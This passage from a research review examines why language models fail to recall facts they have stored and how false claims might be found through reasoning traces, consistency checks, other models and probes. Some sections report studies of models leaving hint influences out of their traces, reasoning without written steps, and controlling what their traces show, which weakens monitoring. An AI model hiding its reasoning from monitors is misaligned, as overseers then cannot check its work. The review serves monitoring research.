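| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But without reasoning, Gemini failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Larger models don't necessarily have fewer of these recall failures. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (one billion weights) to the largest (27 billion), encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

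In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it. It recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so it seems mainly to help a model reach what it already stores. These models also answered more consistently when they reasoned, which would not happen if reasoning only made their guesses more varied. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became less consistent.

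Recall fails most often on obscure facts, even when the model has encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but 63% of those from the least visited. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 21 percentage points to about 12.

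Under this strict definition, a model knows a fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. So for about 18% of encoded facts, it passed the direct questions but failed at least one reverse question, a failure that a tester who asked only direct questions would have missed. For about 9%, it passed the reverse questions but failed at least one direct question.

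WikiProfile covers relatively prominent facts from an encyclopedia, and each question takes only one step to answer, so the results may not carry over to facts from obscure web pages or to questions that combine several facts. Profiling a leading model costs about $500, or 23 cents per fact. At that price, profiling the 280 million facts in the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-weight model would cost $65 million, and someone would first have to list them. The most important limit for studying latent errors is that WikiProfile contains only correct facts, so it shows when a model fails to produce a truth but can't identify the stored falsehoods a model produces.

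### The reversal curse

A model that has learned a fact in one order may fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The training text gave the name first for 30 facts and the description first for another 30, and it worded each fact in 30 ways without changing that order. For facts learned with the description first, the model supplied the right name for 96.7% of new questions that also gave the description first. When questions reversed the training order, it got almost nothing right. For facts learned with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when the question gave the description.

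Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For the 1,573 pairs this produced, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son when given her name. This result is less direct than the first because they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained.

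They read the curse as a basic failure to generalise, in which a model that learns "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". Calderon and colleagues read it as a failure of recall. In their tests, reverse questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. For nine of the 13 models, reverse multiple-choice questions were easier than direct ones. Reasoning also cut GPT-5's gap between the two directions from nine percentage points to two. A model that can't name the band that first played at the Boardwalk may therefore still have stored the fact that it was Oasis.

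If "Oasis" is on the list of options, the model can start from the band and recall the venue, which is the direction it learned. It could do the same in a reasoning trace by listing likely bands and recalling where each one started. A correct answer in either case therefore does not show that the model has a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained several models on the same kind of invented facts and tested them with both open and multiple-choice questions. When Llama 3 8B had learned facts with the name first, it produced the name from the description only 2.7% of the time but picked the right name from four options 78% of the time. When it had learned facts with the description first, it produced the name 86% of the time but picked the right name from a list only 31% of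 the time, barely better than chance.

The second result seems odd because the model did worse when the answer was among the options. When Lin and colleagues had models write down the relevant fact before choosing, the models nearly always started from a name. One model had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, was the composer, and chose him. It had learned to recall the name from the description, but the list led it to start from a name instead. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss a claim that a model would state if asked directly.

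Later work also suggests that models learn each direction separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained in one direction only, the right answer to a reverse question scores no higher than any wrong one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds that even in models that have learned to answer in both directions, the internal states for a fact and for its reverse are far apart, so these models may store two separate entries rather than one two-way link.

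A model that has encoded a fact may therefore be able to recall it in only one direction, unless the training text also stated it in the reverse order. Popular facts are more likely to have appeared in both orders, which may be partly why models recall them more easily.

### Right in one setting, confidently wrong in another

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks the right one from those it gives despite having it. Errors of the second kind are common and differ from model to model.

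In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured this by changing the text before trivia and web-search questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. The new text told the model to be truthful, used a hesitant speaker, described two students who only needed to pass a test, or imitated an ordinary request for help. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong. Errors appeared even after instructions to be truthful. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

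Some of the change may be due to the number of sample questions, since the original test showed the model three with answers and the altered prompts showed only one. That number can't explain differences between the altered prompts, which all had one. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the errors from different kinds of prompt as Giordano and Razniewski did for the Babylon runs, and got values between 0.29 and 0.47. At those values, two kinds of prompt that produced equally many errors would each miss between 36% and 55% of the other's errors.

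Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. An earlier study by the group, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range, 10% to 40%, using the story of Alice and Bob and a request written as if by a child with a school project. Training a model to follow instructions increased the certainty of its errors. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about a fifth of the errors began with a token that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth began with a token at 0.9 or more. A developer who reviewed only uncertain answers would miss these high-certainty errors.

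The confident errors were also more likely than others to recur when the prompt changed. For Mistral 7B on the web-search questions, the overlap between the confident errors from two kinds of prompt was 41%, compared with 14% for equally large random samples of errors. So some confident errors depend on one framing, while others appear under several even though the model answers the plain question correctly.

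Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's text and questions in everyday language. The two findings are compatible because Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, which stay the same if a model gets some facts wrong under a new wording but gets as many others right. Simhi and colleagues started with questions that a model always got right, so they could observe only losses. They also kept the question itself the same and changed the text around it. Even when the average is stable, whether a particular error appears may still depend on the wording.

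### What else is in the prompt

Other questions in the same prompt can affect an answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion weights on five factual questions about each of 600 topics, asked first one at a time and then combined in a single request. Nearly all the models were more accurate when asked one question at a time. In the combined requests, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

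The later questions may have been harder, which could explain part of the drop. Errors also came in runs. After three wrong answers in a row, the next was right only 24% of the time. This could be because one mistake leads to another, or because a model that knows little about a topic gets most of the questions on it wrong. But the comparison between single and combined questions uses the same facts in both, and most of the mismatches were facts that a model got right alone and wrong in the longer answer. A model might similarly answer a single question about medicines A and B correctly, then make the mistake in a treatment plan that also covers diet, dosage and follow-up visits.

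Allowing a model to answer "unsure" changes which of its other answers appear. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used prompts that allowed this answer, then blocked its tokens so that the model had to give another. On questions about well-known subjects, accuracy rose by 1 to 12 percentage points, with the largest gain for Llama 3 70B, from 11% to 23%. The "unsure" option had therefore hidden some correct answers. It presumably hides wrong ones too, as the fall in stubborn errors in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests. A model that shows no errors under cautious instructions may therefore show some when a user insists on a definite answer.

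Reasoning can make a factual error less likely or more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason don't recall facts as well as they can by default, and that telling them to think step by step improves their recall but not their mathematics. But Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents an intermediate fact in its reasoning trace, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Some errors might therefore appear only when reasoning is on.

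A question may also be in a different language from the text in which a model learned a fact. A claim that appears only in Portuguese web pages might be easier to elicit in Portuguese than in English. The experiments above can't test this, because WikiProfile varies only direction and phrasing, and the questions in *HACK* are in English. GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish its inventory of Babylon in Italian, German or French. This shows that language affects what a model produces, but it doesn't show whether particular facts are harder to recall. Developers who test only in English have no good reason to assume that their results hold in other languages.

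### Are false beliefs tied to context too?

If a model's ability to recall a true fact depends on how closely the question resembles the text it learned the fact from, the same may be true of false claims. A single correct answer would then not show that the model hasn't learned the corresponding false claim. This is an inference from studies of mostly correct facts, and no one has established it for the mistakes that models pick up in ordinary training.

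There is reason to expect errors to depend on context as correct knowledge does, because training works the same way whether the text is true or false. The people in Berglund and colleagues' experiment didn't exist, so every statement about them was untrue, and the models still learned those statements in one direction only. However, the invented facts didn't contradict anything the models had learned before. A model that learns a false claim about a real medicine may also have learned correct statements that contradict it, and which of these it outputs could also vary with the question.

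Few studies test this directly, and the closest ones use false facts that researchers have implanted. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 of them, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model would rely on the false fact in tasks that didn't ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model did so for most of the plausible false facts. These facts also persisted when the model was told that its recent training had included something false, and when another model argued against them in a debate. The false law of gravity, which the model used in physics problems but rejected when criticising a text, belongs to a smaller group of false facts that contradict basic knowledge.

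Plausible false beliefs were not confined to one context, but this is weaker evidence against the inference than it seems. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 documents for each false fact, including many different types of text, and found that this variety greatly helped the belief spread. A mistake that a model picks up from a few similar web pages has no such support. It may be closer to the facts that Allen-Zhu and Li presented in a single fixed wording. Their models could recite those facts but hardly ever use them to answer a question.

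Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true. On simple questions, it acted on new false statements 86% of the time without mentioning the prompt as their source. The effect was weaker when a question took the true fact for granted or the user challenged the answer. So whether an error appears can depend on the type of question even when the false fact is in the prompt, though the same may not hold for facts stored in the weights.

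A worked example shows what would follow if the inference is right. Suppose the model learned its false claim from a leaflet stating that patients who take A for a parasitic infection can safely take B for gout. The claim might then appear with the following invented probabilities:

| Form of the prompt | Chance that the answer contains the false claim |
|---|---|
| The leaflet's text, cut off just before the name of B | 95% |
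| "Which gout medicine is safe for a patient taking A?" | 70% |
| "Is it safe to take A and B together?" | 30% |
| "Which antiparasitic medicine is safe for a patient taking B?" | 5% |

If all four forms were equally common, the average would be 50%, the value of u in the original medicine example. That average doesn't show that the last form almost never exposes the error.

Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that the model has stored the claim, and that a model without it would never make this mistake. A clean answer to the last question lowers the 10% only to 9.5%:

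(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = 0.095

A clean answer to the second question lowers the chance to 3.2%. Repeating the last question helps little, because ten clean answers leave the chance at 6.2% even if they are independent. One clean answer to each of the four forms, also assuming independence, lowers it to about 0.1%. Without the leaflet, the other three forms lower it only to 2.2%. But developers can use the leaflet only if they know where the model learned the claim, and they seldom know that for a claim they haven't yet seen.

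## What does re-examining reasoning traces find, and what does it miss?

A model may write down a false claim while answering another question, even when developers don't know which question would expose the claim. Suppose a doctor describes a patient who takes medicine A and has gout and kidney disease, and asks which gout medicine to prescribe. In its reasoning trace, the model considers B, wrongly writes that B is safe with A, rejects B because of the kidney disease, and chooses a third medicine. The final answer is correct and never mentions B, so the false claim appears only in the trace.

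Traces contain many intermediate claims like this that no test question covered. A short answer may state one fact, while a trace draws on 20 by the earlier estimate. Reading traces raises s, the chance that an output shows an error the model has used. If the claim about A and B appears in answers in 10% of the cases where the model relies on it, and in traces in 80%, the same prompts give a checker eight times as many chances to catch it.

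### From a trace to a correction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a wide range of prompts and save its traces along with its answers.
2. Split each trace into short claims that make sense on their own. A language model can do this, turning "it's fine with that" into "B is safe for a patient who takes A".
3. Check each claim against reference works, further samples from the same model, or another model.
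4. Correct the false claims, and any later steps that depend on them.
5. Train the model, or a new one, on the corrected traces.

Niwa and colleagues started from wrong final answers, whereas this procedure can also find a false claim behind a right answer.

The second step is harder than it looks, because a trace also contains guesses that the model later drops. A trace may contain the claim that B is safe and, two lines later, the claim that it isn't. A program that extracts every sentence will report errors the model has already corrected, while one that extracts only conclusions will miss the intermediate claims that make traces worth reading. The program therefore has to label each claim as asserted, merely considered or withdrawn.

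Some errors are omissions, so the trace contains no sentence for a checker to extract. If a model recommends drug B to a patient who takes drug A, and its trace doesn't mention a possible interaction, every claim in the trace may still be true. To find the error, the checker would have to work out what a careful pharmacist would have mentioned, which is a different task from checking what the model wrote.

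Because there are so many claims, even a good checker also raises many false alarms. In the earlier estimate, a million traces use about 6 million different facts. Suppose the model has 1% of these wrong, or 60,000, and the checker catches half of them but also flags 1% of the true ones. It would then flag 30,000 false claims and about 59,000 true ones. Developers who changed every flagged claim would introduce about twice as many errors as they removed. Reviewing the 89,000 flagged claims first would be feasible, since it would take one person about four years at five minutes per claim. But the 30,000 false claims that the checker missed would stay in the traces, and further training would reinforce them.

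Reference works give the strongest evidence for such checks, but they have gaps and contain mistakes. The gaps left many claims in the first GPTKB unconfirmed. As an example of mistakes, Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that about 6.7% of the official answers in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, are wrong. These errors cluster in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics.

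### Influences that traces leave out

A checker can examine only what a trace contains, and models don't write down everything that affects their answers. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favors one of the wrong options. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether it acknowledged the hint in its trace.

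Young recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and had language models judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

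That standard is stricter than claim checking requires, because the claim only has to appear somewhere in the trace, even if it isn't presented as the reason for the answer. A companion study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), comes closer to measuring this. It searched traces and answers separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested.

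| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answer left out the hint in 7,056 cases, and the trace mentioned it in 82% of those. The gain from reading traces varied greatly between models. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained any hint-related words, although 93% of its traces did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared only in the trace in just 19.6% of cases, mostly because its answers mentioned the hint more often.

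Word searches miss paraphrases, and words like "source" or "pattern" can turn up for unrelated reasons. They also count a trace as acknowledging the hint if it mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds. That may be why, when the hint was a professor's opinion, 97.6% of cases contained at least one of the words, while the judges in *Lie to Me* found an acknowledgement of the hint's influence only 53.9% of the time. Young cautions that the difference between the two studies may come from how each measured acknowledgement.

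The 11.8% in the last row suggests how often an influence can be missing from a trace entirely, but the rate may be higher for stored knowledge. A hint is in the prompt, where the model can easily repeat it, and some hints are odd enough that the model may comment on them. In an experiment on logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A false claim that the model treats as ordinary background knowledge may be more like the helpful hints, since nothing marks it as worth mentioning. On the other hand, a model that needs a fact for the next step of a calculation has a reason to write it down that it doesn't have for a professor's opinion. The hint experiments can't show which effect is larger.

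Traces can mislead without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason do this less, but still do it. A tester could check answers about drug interactions the same way, by asking in one prompt whether medicines A and B are safe together and in another whether they are dangerous together. If the model answers yes to both, the tester knows without a reference work that at least one answer is wrong. The test misses the error if the model consistently treats a dangerous pair as safe, because it will then answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and those answers don't contradict each other.

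### More reasoning, less text

Models can also reason through several steps without writing any of them down, and newer models can do more of this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models before release. The institute found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

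In one of the tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with an estimated 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had solved. Because the models were not allowed to write out their working, the test doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra skips steps when it is free to write them.

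In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Developers try to improve prediction with every generation, so the researchers expect traces to become less informative as models grow more capable. They call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor.

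The other measure is how well a model can control the content of its trace. The institute told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This control matters less for mistaken knowledge than for hidden goals, because nobody tells a model to leave medicines A and B out of its trace. But it could matter after repair. If Wang and colleagues are right that training on model-generated text can increase this control, training on corrected traces might teach a model to stop writing a false claim that it still uses.

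Unwritten steps most hinder the search for errors that come from combining facts. In the earlier example, a model knows that A blocks the enzyme that clears B but still calls the pair safe. In a long trace, a checker may see both facts near the wrong conclusion and notice the contradiction. If the model goes straight to a dosing schedule, the checker has only the schedule to examine. Asking for longer reasoning may get the model to write out some of the missing steps, since OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. That study and the institute's tests were mainly about misbehaviour, so they show a trend in what traces reveal but don't measure how many factual errors a reader would miss.

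### Checking a model against itself

Reference works often don't cover obscure claims, so developers may check a claim by asking the same model again. This works well for occasional slips but poorly for false beliefs that the model states consistently. If a model gives a particular wrong date in one answer out of five, the chance that five further independent answers all repeat it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If it states a false belief in 99% of its answers, the chance that five further answers all repeat it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For 15 further answers, the chance is about 86%.

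Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly this affects error detection in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a science dataset. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested several detectors on these errors and, separately, on errors where the answers varied.

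They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range across the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
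| How probable the model found its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's verdict when asked if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The definition nearly guarantees the result in the first row. Tan and colleagues selected errors that didn't vary, so a detector that relies on variation had almost nothing to find. It often scored below 0.5 because some right answers vary a little, which made them look more suspicious than the wrong ones. The last row is more informative because asking the model for a verdict doesn't depend on variation in its answers, and this method still worked less well on self-consistent errors for every model and both sets of questions.

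As models grow, self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors, so repeated sampling misses a greater proportion of them. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more.

Replacing answers that disagree with the majority can even make a model's errors worse. Suppose the model answers the question about A and B wrongly 99 times in 100. Developers would replace the one correct answer with the false claim and then train the model on the result.

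### Checking one model against another

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do, using two public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

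On the first leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same basic design. One pair, a model from Google and one from Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

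More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. The first leaderboard uses MMLU, and if 6.7% of its official answers are wrong, two excellent models will often agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. For a model that scores 90%, these cases could be up to two-thirds of its apparent errors. Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The figures therefore probably overstate how many mistaken beliefs the best models share, but they still give no reason to treat two models' answers as independent evidence.

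Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked down their correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A developer who used an older model to correct a newer model's traces would therefore replace some true claims with the older model's mistakes.

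More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama-3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently only 9.6% of the time. This figure measures something different from the 60%, because it includes questions that the second model answered correctly and requires the same error in every sample. The second model was also five times as large. If it got 40% of these questions wrong, gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, and repeated that answer in every sample in 40% of those, the result would also be 9.6% (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4).

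So a larger model from another family could raise doubts about most of a model's self-consistent errors, at least on trivia and school science. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, so someone still has to look the answer up. The two models may also share more of their errors on obscure claims. If the only text about taking A and B together is one mistaken leaflet, two models that learned from it will agree, and comparing them won't expose the mistake.

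### What a student model inherits

After correcting the traces, developers have to decide which model to train on them. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's initial weights largely determine what happens to the errors that never appeared in the traces.

The simplest choice is to continue training the original model. Any false claim that the traces didn't contain then stays in the weights, unless the training happens to disturb it. Even the claims that developers corrected may remain. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that after unlearning, which is training meant to remove unwanted knowledge from a model, a few steps of further training easily bring the knowledge back. This happened even with an idealised method, in which the model learned to imitate another model that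 had never been trained on the unwanted information, so matching that model's outputs hadn't removed the knowledge. Corrected traces may likewise teach a model to give the right answer about A and B while leaving the old association in the weights, so later training could bring the error back.

The result was different when the student started from random weights. When Lee and colleagues trained such a student to imitate a model that had been through unlearning, it learned the desired behaviour but not the suppressed knowledge. A fresh student can learn only what the teacher's outputs convey, and these no longer conveyed that knowledge. Similarly, if the teacher stores a false claim about A and B but no sampled trace mentions them together, the student should have no way to learn it.

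But the student doesn't learn the truth about the two medicines either, and it loses most of what the teacher knew. By the earlier estimate, a million traces cover only about 2% of that knowledge. Under the same assumptions, only the 10,000 or so most popular facts would appear at least 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed far more than one exposure to store a fact well, so the student would probably retain few of the others. If asked about the medicines, it would have to guess or decline to answer. It might say that they are safe, which would be a new error that happens to match the old one.

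Lee and colleagues also propose a compromise, in which the student is a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its weights. The noise damages what the copy stores, and distillation then restores the behaviour that the teacher's outputs show. A false claim that was never sampled might survive a little noise, while a lot of noise would probably erase it, along with true facts that the traces were too few to restore.

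A student model can pick up more from a teacher's text than the text appears to contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The sequences contained no mention of cats, yet students trained on them sometimes named the cat as their favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with a small Qwen model. It depended on teacher and student having the same base model.

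A very simple model shows why a shared start could matter. Let the model's output for an input x be w·x, which means multiplying each weight by the matching number in the input and adding up the results. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student, and later training changed its weights by d, so that its output is (w + d)·x. One small training step towards that output changes the student's weights by η(d·x)x, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the same direction as the teacher's change, multiply it by d:

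η(d·x)x·d = η(d·x)²

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights v, one of the two factors becomes (w + d − v)·x. The product can then be negative, so imitation may move the student with or against the teacher's change.

Filtering the traces for false claims would not prevent this kind of transfer, because the traces contain none. It is uncertain how far this applies to a single false claim. Unlike a preference for cats, which can affect many outputs, a claim about two medicines affects very few, so training on unrelated traces would probably push the student only weakly towards it. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original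 ones fixed. If the teacher already had the false claim before the two models diverged, the student has it too, without any transfer.

Few developers would train a student on traces alone, because the student would know too little to be useful. They would first train it on a large body of ordinary text, probably much the same text the teacher learned from. If that text includes the mistaken leaflet about A and B, the student can learn the false claim from it, however carefully the developers corrected the teacher's traces.

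## Do internal states show knowledge that answers never do?

A model may rely on a false claim without writing it in a trace or an answer. The claim should still affect the model's internal states, so researchers may be able to find it there. The model's developers can read these states, and so can anyone who downloads the model if its weights are public.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether an answer is correct. Researchers build one as follows:

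1. Collect questions with some right and some wrong answers, and label each answer.
2. Run the model on each question together with an answer, and save the internal state at one layer. This is a list of several thousand numbers, h.
3. Find a list of weights w and a constant b that bring the score below close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
4. Use the same w and b to score answers to other questions.

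score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training a probe doesn't change the model. Because the researchers supply the answers, they can score ones the model would never give.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to test for hidden knowledge, which is knowledge measurable from a model's internal states but not from its answers or token probabilities. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question, they pair every right answer with every wrong answer, score both, and calculate:

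K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A perfect ranking gives a K of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The scores can be external, using only the model's token probabilities, or internal, using its internal states, so the same formula measures both external and internal knowledge.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored six possible answers, using the model Gemma 2 9B.

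| Answer | Right? | Probability that the model writes it | Probability that the model judges it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

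Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", and it is least likely to write "Volvo Buses", so K is 3/8 when answers are scored by probability. When the model judges each answer, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two. The tie doesn't count, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its scores are all below 0.5, so using it as a yes-or-no test with a cut-off at 0.5 would have rejected both right answers.

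### A thousand samples without the right answer

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with public weights (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model graded the answers. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions.

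The probe gave a higher average K than any external method for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama could recognise many right answers when asked to judge them. Asking the model to judge answers was the best external method for all three models, so a tester who can suggest possible answers can learn more than one who only reads what a model writes.

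For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% under the stricter conditions that no sampled answer was right in any wording and that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. By the rule of three, the chance of a right answer after 1,000 misses is probably below about 0.3% per sample. A developer who relied on those samples would probably conclude that the model didn't have the fact.

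A probe can only rank the answers it is given. The most probable answer was right 21.2% of the time on average, and letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but developers can't add an answer they don't know. Even with the true answer on the list, the probe didn't rank it first for most of the questions that had no correct sample.

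### How much of this knowledge is really hidden?

One objection is that a trained probe may add information that didn't come from the model. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe couldn't simply have learned the answers. It may still have learned general signs of a right answer, because its right examples were the model's most probable answers, while its wrong examples were sampled at temperature 2, which can produce odd text.

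*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. They had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then predicted which conclusions were right from ten visible features, such as length and format. For a model with four billion weights, these features scored 0.947 and a probe scored 0.818, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features worked because many wrong answers were fragments. The answers to Gekhman and colleagues' questions are short names of people and companies, which offer fewer such clues, but a similar test on those questions would show whether visible text explains part of the gap.

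Villuri and colleagues also found that token probabilities can reveal most of what a probe does. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored 0.964 at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.887 on the same task, because it tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the token probabilities.

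By the definition above, most of that knowledge was not hidden. But a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt, while a question about the Volvo B58 requires a stored fact.

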